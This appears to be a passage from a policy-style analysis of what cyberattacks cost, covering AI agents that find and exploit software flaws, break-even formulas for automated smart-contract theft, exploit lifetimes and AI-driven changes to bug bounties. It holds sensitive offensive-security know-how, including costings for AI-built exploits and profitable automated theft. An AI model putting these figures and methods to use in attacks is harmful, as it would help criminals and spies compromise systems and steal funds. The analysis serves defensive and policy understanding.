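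The prices are probably a poor guide to the cost of hacking well-defended targets. The Associated Press's initial review of the leaked files found no sign that i-Soon had hacked any NATO country, although the later indictment lists American government agencies among its victims. A foreign company also couldn't simply have hired i-Soon on the same terms. But a ministry that had assumed from brokers' price lists that espionage costs millions would have badly overestimated what it cost China.

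### Attacks that cost more than they yield

Some defenders call a system secure if an attack would cost more than it yields, rather than setting a budget. Blaze and colleagues reasoned this way about 75-bit keys. A $300 million machine could have found one about every 70 days, at $19 million per key, and they wrote that the victims "would have to be fat targets indeed". They thought it would be hard to justify spending $300 million to read one target's messages, but a machine that could break DES, which was used all over the world, might well be worth it.

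The rule works fairly well for criminals, who tend to choose cheap, profitable attacks. The group behind the SamSam ransomware, which locked victims' files until they paid, attacked between 2015 and 2018 using flaws that had been public since 2010 to 2012. It had reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018, according to RAND, so it had little reason to buy a zero-day. A victim who had installed the old patches might have been safe simply because the group could attack others who had not.

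Applying the rule requires an estimate of what the attacker would gain, which can differ greatly from what the victim would lose. The NotPetya attack destroyed many organisations' data and cost them an estimated $10 billion or more, but destroying data doesn't by itself earn the attacker anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the value of stolen AI research depends on who receives it. A method for training a better model is worth little to a gang without the computers, data and engineers to use it, unless the gang can sell it to someone who has them. The gang's yield is then whatever that buyer would pay, and the defender may not know such a buyer exists.

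The rule is much harder to apply to states. i-Soon's alleged victims included a religious leader, critics of the Chinese government and newspapers that published their views. Chinese agencies paid up to $75,000 for an inbox. A thief would find little to sell in a dissident's inbox, so by the rule even a cheap attack on it would make no sense.

One could replace the yield with the most that a state would pay, and i-Soon's prices are some of the best evidence of that. But they show only the minimum a state would pay. An agency that paid $75,000 for an inbox might have paid $750,000 if it had to, so a defence that raised the cost to $80,000 might not have deterred it. The most a state would pay can also change overnight, for example when a little-known exile becomes the leader of a protest movement. A budget avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on what the target is worth.

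*Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* also objects to setting a budget. It argues that an organisation can rarely identify its attackers and has even more trouble judging how powerful they are. It proposes instead to take a level of security that was good enough in the past and adjust it for later progress. Its calculations start from the assumption that DES was good enough for commercial use until 1982.

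Someone still has to judge what attackers can afford. When the government proposed DES in the 1970s, some critics estimated that a machine costing about $20 million could find a key every day, according to Blaze and colleagues. Calling DES good enough for commercial use despite that estimate assumes that nobody would spend $20 million to read commercial messages. Stating the budget lets everyone see that assumption and dispute it.

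The best argument for budgets is that they are explicit and can be combined with other assumptions about the attacker. A designer could require a system to withstand ten experienced professionals working for four months with $1 million on top of their salaries. The designer could also assume that these attackers have no help from insiders, no protection from prosecution, no stock of exploits and only publicly available AI models. A company worried about China could keep the $1 million but assume the attackers have protection from prosecution and 50 zero-days.

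RAND's tiers already combine several such attributes, but they rank attackers on a single scale, where those in each tier can do everything the weaker ones can and more. Real attackers don't always fit that scale. i-Soon had more than 100 employees at times and apparently had state protection, which matches RAND's $10 million tier, but it sold some of its operations for little more than the $10,000 budget RAND assigns to a lone professional.

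## How AI changes the cost of finding and exploiting flaws

According to Ablon and Bogart, a person needs about a month to find a flaw and three weeks to build an exploit for it. AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and act on the results, sometimes do both within hours. Model developers charge by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes, so researchers can calculate the cost of each attempt. Their published figures range from about a dollar to $20,000, mostly because researchers count different things.

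### One run or the whole search

OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security, and many firewalls run it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, had Anthropic's model search OpenBSD's code about a thousand times. In each run, the model got a copy of the software, a file to focus on and a short instruction to find a security flaw. One run, which cost less than $50, found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs together cost just under $20,000.

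Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. An attacker who doesn't know where the flaw is must also pay for the failed runs. The average run cost $20 and one in a thousand found this flaw, so each success costs $20,000, 400 times the cost of the successful run. At Ablon and Bogart's rates, $20,000 pays for about five weeks of an expert's time.

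An attacker could stop searching once the model found a flaw. If the flaw is in one of a thousand files and the model never misses it, he would find it halfway through on average, after spending $10,000. But he would also pay to search programs in which the model can find nothing. If only one program in four had a flaw the model could find, he would on average spend $60,000 on three failed searches and then $10,000 on the fourth program. The $50 figure applies only to an attacker who already knows where to look, for example because a patch shows which lines the maker changed.

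The $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings. If there were 40, each cost about $500, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who can use any of them. But Carlini and colleagues considered the 27-year-old flaw the most critical finding, and it only crashes machines, so a spy who wanted to read files on an OpenBSD server would presumably have got nothing useful for the money.

It is also hard to estimate a success rate from one success. If the true chance were one in 3,000 per run, a thousand runs would still have a 28% chance of finding the flaw, and the average cost per success would be $60,000. Anthropic chose this case because it was striking, so an ordinary search probably gives worse value.

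### Exploits for known flaws

An attacker who starts from a known flaw spends much less on failed attempts. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to build an exploit for each, and more than half of the attempts worked. The two exploits they describe cost under $1,000 and under $2,000, and each took less than a day. Even if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them would keep the cost per working exploit below twice these figures.

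Both exploits give an ordinary user full control of a machine, so the attacker must already have access to it. They also need a setting that is turned off on most well-secured machines. Still, cheap exploits for known flaws may matter more than cheap zero-days, since so many attacks rely on known flaws. Carlini and colleagues say that building such an exploit from a patch used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks.

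In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) gave AI agents an unpublished flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. He switched on various modern defences and asked for exploits that made QuickJS do something it normally can't, such as start another program. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in four. An Opus 4.5 run that used its full token allowance cost about $30. The hardest exploit took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and $50, but because Heelan was running four agents in parallel, he puts the true cost at about $150.

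These costs exclude finding the flaw, which another of Heelan's agents had done, and Heelan's own work on the test. QuickJS is also at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, so $150 is not the price of a browser exploit. *I let Claude Opus to write me a Chrome exploit*, by the security company Hacktron, describes trying the same thing on Chrome with flaws that Google had already fixed. Over 22 sessions, Claude tried 27 approaches that failed before finding one that worked, and the person in charge had to steer it constantly.

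Newer models fail less often. Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on known flaws in Firefox, and it produced 181 working exploits. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. Even if each Mythos Preview run cost five times as much, the cost per exploit would have fallen about eighteenfold from one model to the next. (The test used a version of Firefox without the sandbox, so a real attack would need at least one more exploit.)

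Against some defences, spending on Mythos Preview did not produce a working exploit. Several thousand scans of the Linux kernel found many flaws, including some that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the model could not turn any of those into a working remote attack. If each scan cost $20, as it did for OpenBSD, 3,000 scans would cost $60,000. Like an unclaimed bounty, the failure suggests that a remote Linux exploit costs more than this, at least with this model and this method, but it is little guide to the cost with a better model.

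### What it costs to find a flaw

The largest test of AI flaw-finding with published costs is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of the competition. For the final, the organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, and also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA elsewhere says the systems found 86% of the planted flaws, apparently because it divided by the 63 challenges that ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* mentions, rather than by 70.

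DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000 and the cost per success at about $152. The agency compared the cost per success with bug bounties, which pay from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a success could be proof that a flaw existed, a patch, an assessment of someone else's report or a combination of these. The two figures imply about 2,360 successes, far more than the number of flaws, so presumably many of the successes came from different teams solving the same task.

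An attacker gains nothing from finding the same flaw twice, so the relevant cost is the $359,000 divided by the 72 different flaws, or about $5,000 per flaw. That is over thirty times the figure DARPA quotes. The $5,000 includes spending on patches, which an attacker would not need, but leaves out the cost of the teams' work on their systems and of turning a proof of a flaw into an exploit.

Only $82,000 of the total went to language models. The rest went to other computing, so a study that counted only model fees would have reported less than a quarter of the cost.

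Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, counted only model fees as costs but measured the results in bounty dollars. They rebuilt 25 open-source systems containing 40 flaws that had earned people rewards of $10 to $30,485. An agent had up to three attempts at each task. To succeed, it had to write an attack that worked on the flawed software and failed once a patch was in place. The best performer, OpenAI's o3 model running in the company's coding tool, Codex, found five of the 40 flaws. Those five had earned their original finders a total of $3,720. All its attempts, including the failures, cost $123, or about $25 per flaw found.

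A bounty hunter may not get a thirtyfold return, because Zhang and colleagues had chosen systems in which somebody had already found a flaw worth paying for. They also installed software and filled databases by hand, and say that adding a system and its tasks took up to tens of hours. At Ablon and Bogart's rate of about $100 an hour, spending ten hours preparing each of the 25 systems would cost $25,000, nearly seven times the rewards. However, the agents may have found more flaws than the benchmark recorded, because its scoring gave little credit for flaws it didn't already include.

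The software around a model also affects the cost. When Zhang and colleagues ran o3 in their own simpler agent, the run cost $368 and found nothing. After they told the Codex agent which category of flaw to look for, its rewards rose to $6,630 and its costs fell slightly. In another task, they gave agents a full description of the flaw and asked only for an exploit. The best agent succeeded 27 times out of 40 for $63, or a little over $2 per exploit. These were 2025 models, so the costs are out of date, but the tenfold gap between finding a flaw and exploiting a known one fits the Mythos Preview results.

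### When the loot has a price too

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds cryptocurrency and moves it according to fixed rules. Researchers can copy the blockchain into a simulator, attack the contract there and measure how much money they can take. They can then compare the attack's cost with its yield without guessing what the stolen goods are worth.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench, a set of 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together exploited 207 of them for a simulated $550 million. The researchers note that this total doesn't measure profit, because they had picked contracts they knew were vulnerable. So they also ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws.

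The search cost $3,476, an average of $1.22 per run. It found two flaws, at a cost of $1,738 each, and each yielded $1,847 on average. The total profit was $218, about the cost of two hours of an expert's time. If searches of this size find two flaws on average, about one in seven will find none, and the attacker will lose the full $3,476.

The amount an attacker can take also depends on timing. One of the two contracts would have yielded about $2,500 when GPT-5 attacked it in the simulator in October 2025, but nearly $19,000 in June, when it held more money. Four days after the agent discovered the flaw in the other contract, a real attacker who had found it independently used it to take about $1,000.

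Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, included such competition in their calculation. Their system, A1, lets a model write an attack, test it in a simulator and try again, up to five times. An attack succeeds if it ends with more of the blockchain's currency than it started with. They tested six models twice on each of 36 contracts that attackers had robbed. The 432 experiments cost $335, or $2.70 per successful attack. (Gervais and Zhou give an overall success rate of 16.8%, which would make it about $4.60, but the results they list for the individual models add up to 124 successes, or 29%.)

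For someone who scans contracts without knowing which are vulnerable, they use this formula:

expected profit per contract = v × w × s × L − c

The scan breaks even when L = c / (v × w × s), where L is the loot and c is the cost of analysing one contract. The share of contracts with an exploitable flaw is v, the chance of finishing before somebody else uses the flaw is w, and the chance that the model succeeds is s.

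An analysis with OpenAI's o3-pro, the best model Gervais and Zhou tested, cost $3.59 on average. If it began as soon as the flaw appeared, it had a 46.5% chance of succeeding in time (w × s). If one contract in a thousand is vulnerable, as Gervais and Zhou assume, an attacker would need about $7,700 of loot per successful attack to break even. Xiao and colleagues' two finds in 2,849 contracts suggest this assumption is reasonable. A week's delay lowers the chance of success to 21% and raises the break-even loot to about $17,100.

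Gervais and Zhou put the threshold at $6,000 for attackers, which is roughly what the formula gives without competition, and at $60,000 for defenders. The tenfold gap would follow if a defender earns a bounty worth a tenth of the money at risk while a thief takes all of it. On those terms, defenders who search for profit would leave contracts holding less than $60,000 to thieves.

The table shows how much the published costs depend on what the researchers asked for. None of them includes people's time.

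| Study | Target | Model | What counted as success | Cost per success | Failed runs included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Open-source code with planted flaws | Each team's own system | A proof, patch or assessment | $152, or about $5,000 per different flaw | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 25 systems with flaws that had earned bounties | o3 in Codex | An attack that a patch stops | $25 | Yes |
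| Gervais and Zhou | 36 contracts that attackers had robbed | Six models | A profit in the simulator | $2.70 | Yes |
| Xiao and colleagues | 2,849 contracts with no known flaw | GPT-5 | A profit in the simulator | $1,738 | Yes |
| Heelan | QuickJS, with the flaw supplied | GPT-5.2 | Writing a file despite the defences (hardest task) | $150 | Yes, the parallel runs |
| Carlini and colleagues | OpenBSD | Mythos Preview | One severe flaw | Under $20,000 | Yes |
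| Carlini and colleagues | Linux, with the flaw supplied | Mythos Preview | Full control of the machine | Under $1,000 and under $2,000 | No |

Smart contracts are unusual because the exploit is nearly the whole attack. The thief doesn't have to send anyone a message, move through a network or find a buyer for stolen documents. Apart from labour, the $1,738 is therefore close to the full cost of a theft. The costs of finding flaws in OpenBSD or exploiting them in Linux cover only part of an attack.

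### Did Mythos Preview make flaws cheaper to find?

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on the Mythos model in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills and reached different conclusions about each.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploitation benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic's researchers also see exploitation as the main change. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to combine its findings into complete attacks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview also exploited every SCONE-bench vulnerability that Anthropic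 tested it on. Anthropic rates its successor, Mythos 5, as only modestly better at such tasks.

This is strong evidence of a jump in ability, but an index of benchmark scores doesn't measure how much cheaper a real exploit became. One of the benchmarks turns off the standard defences, and several give the model a description of the flaw.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that in May 2026 the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations was 3.6 times its 2025 level. But organisations may also have searched more, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to those securing their software with Mythos Preview. If they searched 3.6 times as much, each flaw cost as much to find as before.

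Tests on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, give the most reason for scepticism. Its developers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI also cites a claim by the startup AISLE that even small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw is easier once somebody has shown that it exists, so AISLE's claim is weak evidence about the cost of finding flaws.

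The curl result shows that the next flaw costs more to find when others have already searched the same code, but Mythos Preview may still be better than earlier models on code that nobody has checked with AI. If earlier models were already good at finding flaws, as Epoch AI concludes, then the cost had fallen and estimates based on human labour were out of date before Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026.

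How much an attacker saves therefore depends on how much he spends on each step. Building the exploit accounted for only about $13,000 of the earlier $64,000 estimate for a working exploit, so making that step cheaper could save no more than that. Building probably makes up a larger share of the cost of a phone chain, which needs several exploits that work together despite strong defences, so the saving there could be much greater.

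Epoch AI did find one practical improvement in the search itself. Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, so people needed less time to check its reports.

### Which parts of an attack get cheaper

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is that it could sharply reduce the cost of stages that used to be slow, expensive or difficult. The paper divides an attack into seven stages: studying the target, preparing the tools, delivering them, exploiting a flaw, installing a program, controlling it remotely and carrying out the attack's purpose.

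They borrow their method from economists, who measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods year after year. Their "basket of cyber goods" contains seven common kinds of attack, including phishing, ransomware and zero-days, chosen by drawing on over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. For each kind, they use records of real break-ins and experts' estimates to look for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or skill from attackers. Then they test a model on those stages and combine the results into a score for how much the model could change the cost of attacks.

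The first results, for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now mainly of historical interest. The model solved 11 of 50 challenges. It did best at avoiding detection and similar tasks, with a 40% success rate, and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, with about 6%. Mythos Preview has since shown that models need not be weak at exploitation. The framework also doesn't give dollar figures, so a 40% success rate suggests that a stage of an attack could get cheaper, but not by how much.

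The earlier invented example of three routes into a company shows why it matters which stage of an attack AI makes cheaper. For an attacker with no other targets, the cheapest route was stolen access, at $430,000. Suppose AI cuts the cost of the exploit chain by 90%, from $3 million to $300,000. With an average of two attempts at $50,000 each, that route now costs $400,000, so the cost of compromising the company falls by only 7%. An attacker who spreads the chain over 20 targets gains much more, because the cost per target falls from $250,000 to $115,000.

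Suppose instead that exploits stay expensive and AI halves the work that follows a break-in. In the example, each attempt with stolen access cost $43,000, of which $40,000 paid people to explore the network and copy the data. Halving that labor cost brings an attempt down to $23,000 and a success to $230,000. The attacker with one target saves far more from this than from a 90% cut in the price of exploits.

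Models are getting better at this work too. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests them on simulated networks, where an agent has to find and carry out a series of steps on its own. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on these tests. Epoch AI reports that the model completed one simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. A later version was the first model to clear all of AISI's simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

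Heelan argues that success in a simulation may not translate into an equally cheap attack. An agent can build an exploit on its owner's computer, where a failed attempt uses only tokens and the agent can check whether the exploit works. Inside somebody else's network, one wrong step can alert the defenders and end the operation. An agent that succeeds three times in ten is useful in a simulation that can be restarted, but a spy with one target may get only one attempt.

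Heelan suggests watching for companies that sell agents to run other firms' computer systems without supervision. As in hacking, one mistake in that work, such as deleting a live database, can be irreversible. In January 2026 he knew of no company that had fully automated it. He expected attackers to try full automation, and pointed to a Chinese group that had used Anthropic's models to orchestrate attacks.

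### The costs that remain

Early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 told Axios that people still have to direct the models and check their output (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). Checking can cost more than the search. If the OpenBSD search produced 40 reports and an expert needed a day for each, the labour would cost about $34,000 at Ablon and Bogart's rates, compared with under $20,000 for the model.

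Defenders bear more of the cost of checking reports than attackers do. Anthropic hired security professionals to validate reports by hand before sending them to software makers, to avoid flooding them with poor ones. The professionals agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. An attacker with 40 reports doesn't need to know which are real, because he can ask for exploits, run them on his own machine and keep one that works.

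An attacker using AI may not need much skill to find and exploit a flaw. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. This lowers the cost of expertise more than a comparison of hourly rates suggests, because people without such training could not have built the exploit on their own. But Anthropic was withholding the model from the public.

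An attacker who uses AI still has to pay for most of what an exploit's price leaves out, such as untraceable servers and a hidden implant. In Tierney and colleagues' model, the exploit is 17% of an operation's development cost. If AI made the exploit free but changed nothing else, the attacker would still have to pay the other 83%.

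## How exploit and bounty prices have responded to AI

If AI makes a flaw ten times cheaper to find, the price of an exploit for it may fall by less than that, or even rise. Cheaper searches let more people offer exploits, which lowers prices. But software makers can use the same models to find and fix flaws, which leaves attackers with fewer flaws to exploit and less time to exploit them.

### Why cheaper discovery need not mean cheaper exploits

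Suppose a program has 100 flaws an attacker could use. Ninety are shallow and cost $50,000 each to find, and ten are deep and cost $1 million each. A new AI model lowers these costs to $500 and $200,000. An attacker who searches before the maker does now pays $500. But if the maker searches first and fixes the 90 shallow flaws, the attacker has to pay $200,000 for a deep one, which is four times what he would have paid for a shallow one before the model existed, even though every flaw is now cheaper to find.

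A shorter life also changes what an exploit is worth. If it brings the buyer a benefit of b a month, and h is the chance that it stops working in any given month, then

value to the buyer = b / h

Suppose a spy agency values the access an exploit provides at $100,000 a month. If h, the monthly chance that the exploit stops working, is 2%, the exploit lasts 50 months on average and is worth $5 million. If h is 20%, it lasts five months on average and is worth $500,000, and the agency won't pay more than that however hard the exploit was to build.

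An agency that needs uninterrupted access must also buy a replacement each time an exploit dies, so on average it spends

cost per year = 12 × h × price

At $3 million per exploit and an h of 2%, the agency spends $720,000 a year. If AI cuts the price to $300,000 but raises h to 20%, the agency's spending stays the same. An analyst who looked only at the price would wrongly conclude that this kind of spying had become ten times cheaper.

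People who sell exploits expect them to stay usable for less time. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) uses the term "half-day" for an exploit that the software's maker doesn't know about, but that the buyer should expect to lose soon because AI models search the software so heavily. D'Antoine, who runs Margin Research, a company in the exploit trade, thinks a half-day is briefly worth as much as any other zero-day, and that the market could swing quickly between glut and shortage. Buyers also run a higher risk of paying for an exploit that they already own or that a rival has too. She gives no prices, so this is an insider's forecast, not a measurement.

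How soon somebody else finds a flaw depends partly on whether they use the same tools. Vlcek, in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, argues that a flaw that a simple prompt to a public model can reveal has almost no exclusive value, because every other user of that model can find it too. A flaw that the shared models all miss may stay secret as long as before. Vlcek's company, AISLE, sells its own flaw finder, so it benefits if people believe public models aren't enough. It does have some evidence for this. It says it found six flaws in curl after OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had found none, and that curl's maintainers patched all six.

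Exploit chains are especially vulnerable to faster patching because a chain breaks when the software maker fixes any one of its flaws. If each flaw has a 5% chance of being fixed in any month, an exploit that uses one flaw lasts 20 months on average, and a chain of three flaws lasts seven. If another suitable flaw remains, the owner can use it to repair the chain, and AI makes that easier.

Neglected products are different because their flaws are fixed slowly. Their makers may not search for flaws, or their owners may not install the patches. For these products, AI makes exploits cheaper to produce without shortening the time they stay usable. Vlcek points out that the most dangerous flaw for a typical company is in something like a file transfer tool or an email gateway, not an iPhone. In Tierney and colleagues' small sample, flaws in company network equipment and servers stayed usable for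 about three years.

| Target | Supply of exploits | Life of an exploit | Expected price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow flaws in well-maintained software | Rises at first, then falls as makers fix them | Very short | Falls steeply |
| Full phone chains | Depends on how many deep flaws AI can find | Shorter | Uncertain, because they may cost more to build but are worth less to each buyer |
| Neglected products | Rises | Long | Falls, although each exploit is as useful as before |

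Exploits in well-maintained software appear to be losing their secrecy faster. One iPhone update, iOS 26.6, fixed nearly 90 flaws, several of which AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI had helped to identify, according to HWSW's *Túlterhelik az Apple-t az AI miatt megszaporodott hibajelentések*. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the patch was public, when he had only a rough idea of what the flaw was. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days, will shorten the time it gives makers to fix a flaw before it publishes the details to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*. A shorter deadline could also help attackers, because a maker that misses it would leave its users exposed to a published flaw.

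Attackers are also quicker to use flaws that have become public. SANS cites the Zero Day Clock project's estimate that the mean time from disclosure to confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2019 to less than a day in 2026. The method may explain some of that drop. If the project groups flaws by year of disclosure, the 2026 figure can't yet include flaws that attackers first exploit in later years. But if the trend is real, criminals have less reason to pay for a zero-day, because they can use public flaws against anyone who is slow to patch.

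None of this measures how long a secret exploit now lasts. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, thinks Ablon and Bogart's estimate of 6.9 years is almost certainly too long for 2026. That seems right for exploits against Chrome or an iPhone, but less certain for those against an old router.

### Worthless reports and valid ones

Bounty programmes have had to deal with many more reports since AI tools became common. A flood of valid reports means that flaws have become easier to find. A flood of worthless ones only makes the programme more expensive to run. If the maker pays a reward R for each valid report, spends k on checking each report and finds that a share g are valid, then

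cost per valid flaw = R + k / g

If each check costs $200 and half the reports are valid, checking adds $400 to the cost of each real flaw. If only one report in 20 is valid, it adds $4,000. The maker may then cut its rewards or close the programme, even though real flaws are as hard to find as ever and attackers have gained nothing.

curl's bounty ended mainly for this reason. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026 because of what its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, calls slop. In his slides, Stenberg estimates that slop made up 30–70% of submissions. *AI bug bounty in 2026*, a blog post, gives a worse figure, with less than 5% of reports legitimate. The two could both be right, since an honest and careful report can still be wrong.

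Stenberg had tried other remedies, according to LWN. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little. From February 2026, people could still report flaws but were not paid, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

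AI had also helped curl. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. AI caused the change in curl's reward, but the change does not measure the cost of attacking curl. The new reward of zero does not mean that curl's flaws are worthless, and AISLE's six finds came after the bounty had closed.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs for open-source projects with funding from software companies, paused new submissions in March 2026 for nearly the opposite reason. HackerOne said that AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster and in more software, which had upset the balance between finding and fixing them. The programme had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% of payouts going to people who found flaws and 20% supporting fixes, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts,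 Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. If HackerOne is right, the price of such flaws should fall, because the scarce resource is now people's time to write patches. But HackerOne's business is running bounties, so it might prefer this explanation to one about low-quality AI reports, and its statement doesn't establish how many of the reports were valid.

Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, then also paused its bounty. The program had relied on money from the Internet Bug Bounty since 2016 and stopped paying when that funding stopped, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. AI was only an indirect cause, and the pause did not reflect any conclusion about how hard Node.js is to attack.

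Google's open-source bounty seems closer to curl's case. In March 2026, Google complained of reports that contained hallucinations or described flaws with little effect on security, and began to demand stronger proof, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). This evidently didn't solve the problem, because when Google stopped taking reports of flaws in its open-source products that autumn, it said many of the automated submissions were invalid, according to Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (2026).

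Apple told the Financial Times that AI had increased both the detection of real flaws and the number of poor reports from amateurs, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple limits bug bounty programs* (2026). In June it capped the number of reports a researcher can have open and added a 30-day cooling-off period, though researchers can ask for a higher limit. The Italian start-up Bynario said it had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in three weeks in the latest version of macOS, including a chain that could give an attacker full control of the computer.

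A cap on reports like Apple's could leave some flaws unpatched for longer. Someone who finds 50 flaws but can submit only 10 reports has to hold back the other 40 or ask for a higher limit. Until someone reports those flaws to Apple, an attacker who knows of them can keep using them. Some finders might also sell the flaws they can't report, which would increase the supply to brokers.

### Which rewards fell and which rose

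Google's bounty changes in spring 2026 look much like what the theory predicts. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google cut the base reward for a memory flaw in Chrome to $500, and that researchers complained some rewards were a tenth of what they had been. Google also ended bonuses from 2025 for more advanced Chrome attacks, citing a surge in AI-driven submissions. At the same time, it raised its top reward for a zero-click attack on the Titan M security chip in its Pixel phones from $1 million to $1.5 million.

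AI clearly contributed to the cuts. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that, according to Google, AI had made it much easier to explain the cause of a flaw, suggest a fix and find variants of known problems. Google's own tools could do some of this too, so it no longer needed to pay outsiders for long explanations and wanted a short proof that the flaw existed instead. Part of the cut therefore reflects a change in what Google was buying, since a $500 reward for a bare proof pays for less work than a larger reward for a full analysis.

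Google also expected its total payments to rise in 2026, from a record $17.1 million in 2025. If the average reward fell by half, the total would rise only if Google paid for more than twice as many reports. So it apparently expected many more valid reports as well as more worthless ones.

The increases for Android are harder to attribute. Google said it wanted to reward flaws that AI tools have difficulty finding, but also that it had been changing its products to make full exploit chains harder to achieve. Either reason would justify a higher reward. The rewards for a Titan M attack with persistence, a Titan M attack without it, and stealing data from the secure element all rose by exactly 50%, so Google more likely decided to spend 50% more on this kind of research than estimated the difficulty of each attack.

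In October, Google raised its ordinary Chrome rewards again. According to Gangwar, the base reward rose from $500 to $2,000, and reports of certain crashes and controlled reads of memory in Chrome's browser, graphics and network processes now earn $4,000. Simple flaws are very unlikely to have become four times harder to find in five months while AI models were improving. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new focus on complex memory flaws. The spring cuts may have discouraged the people whose reports Google wanted.

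The maximum for a full Chrome chain stayed at $250,000 through all of this, and in October a company collected it with help from AI. XBOW, which builds automated hacking tools, used a public OpenAI model to develop a chain of three flaws in six days, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026). The chain let an attacker run code on Windows, and Google has fixed all three flaws. Cubbins (2026), in *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*, reports the payment. (It equalled the record: Google had already paid that much for Chrome chains in 2025.)

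Six days of work by ten people would cost about $50,000 at Ablon and Bogart's rates. Even if the model's fees doubled that, the reward would be two and a half times the cost. We don't know how many people worked on it or how many earlier attempts failed, so the real margin could be smaller. But the case is evidence that AI affects more than shallow flaws. It also shows both effects. A Chrome chain became cheaper to build, and once XBOW reported it, any attacker who relied on one of its three flaws lost an exploit.

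XBOW could perhaps have asked for far more elsewhere. Crowdfense's 2024 list offered up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit, according to SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*. But a company that sells security tools has reasons to prefer Google's payment and the publicity.

### Why broker prices have barely moved

Crowdfense was offering up to $7 million for iPhone exploits and $5 million for Android ones in 2026, according to ForkLog. Those maximums were the same in 2024, before AI models could build serious exploits.

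Vlcek treats high broker prices as proof that finding flaws has not become a commodity. He traces the top offer from $1.5 million in 2016 to $7–9 million "today", but the last figure matches Crowdfense's 2024 list, so the rise happened before the change he wants to test. His comparison shows that a decade of older automated tools, such as fuzzers, did not bring the top offers down, but it can't show how the models of 2026 have affected them. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* places such price lists sixth in its eight grades of evidence, with the label "offer only".

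The unchanged offers could mean that AI has had little effect on phone exploit chains, or that larger supply and greater scarcity have cancelled out each other's effects on price. Other things also changed in the same period, and some would push prices up.

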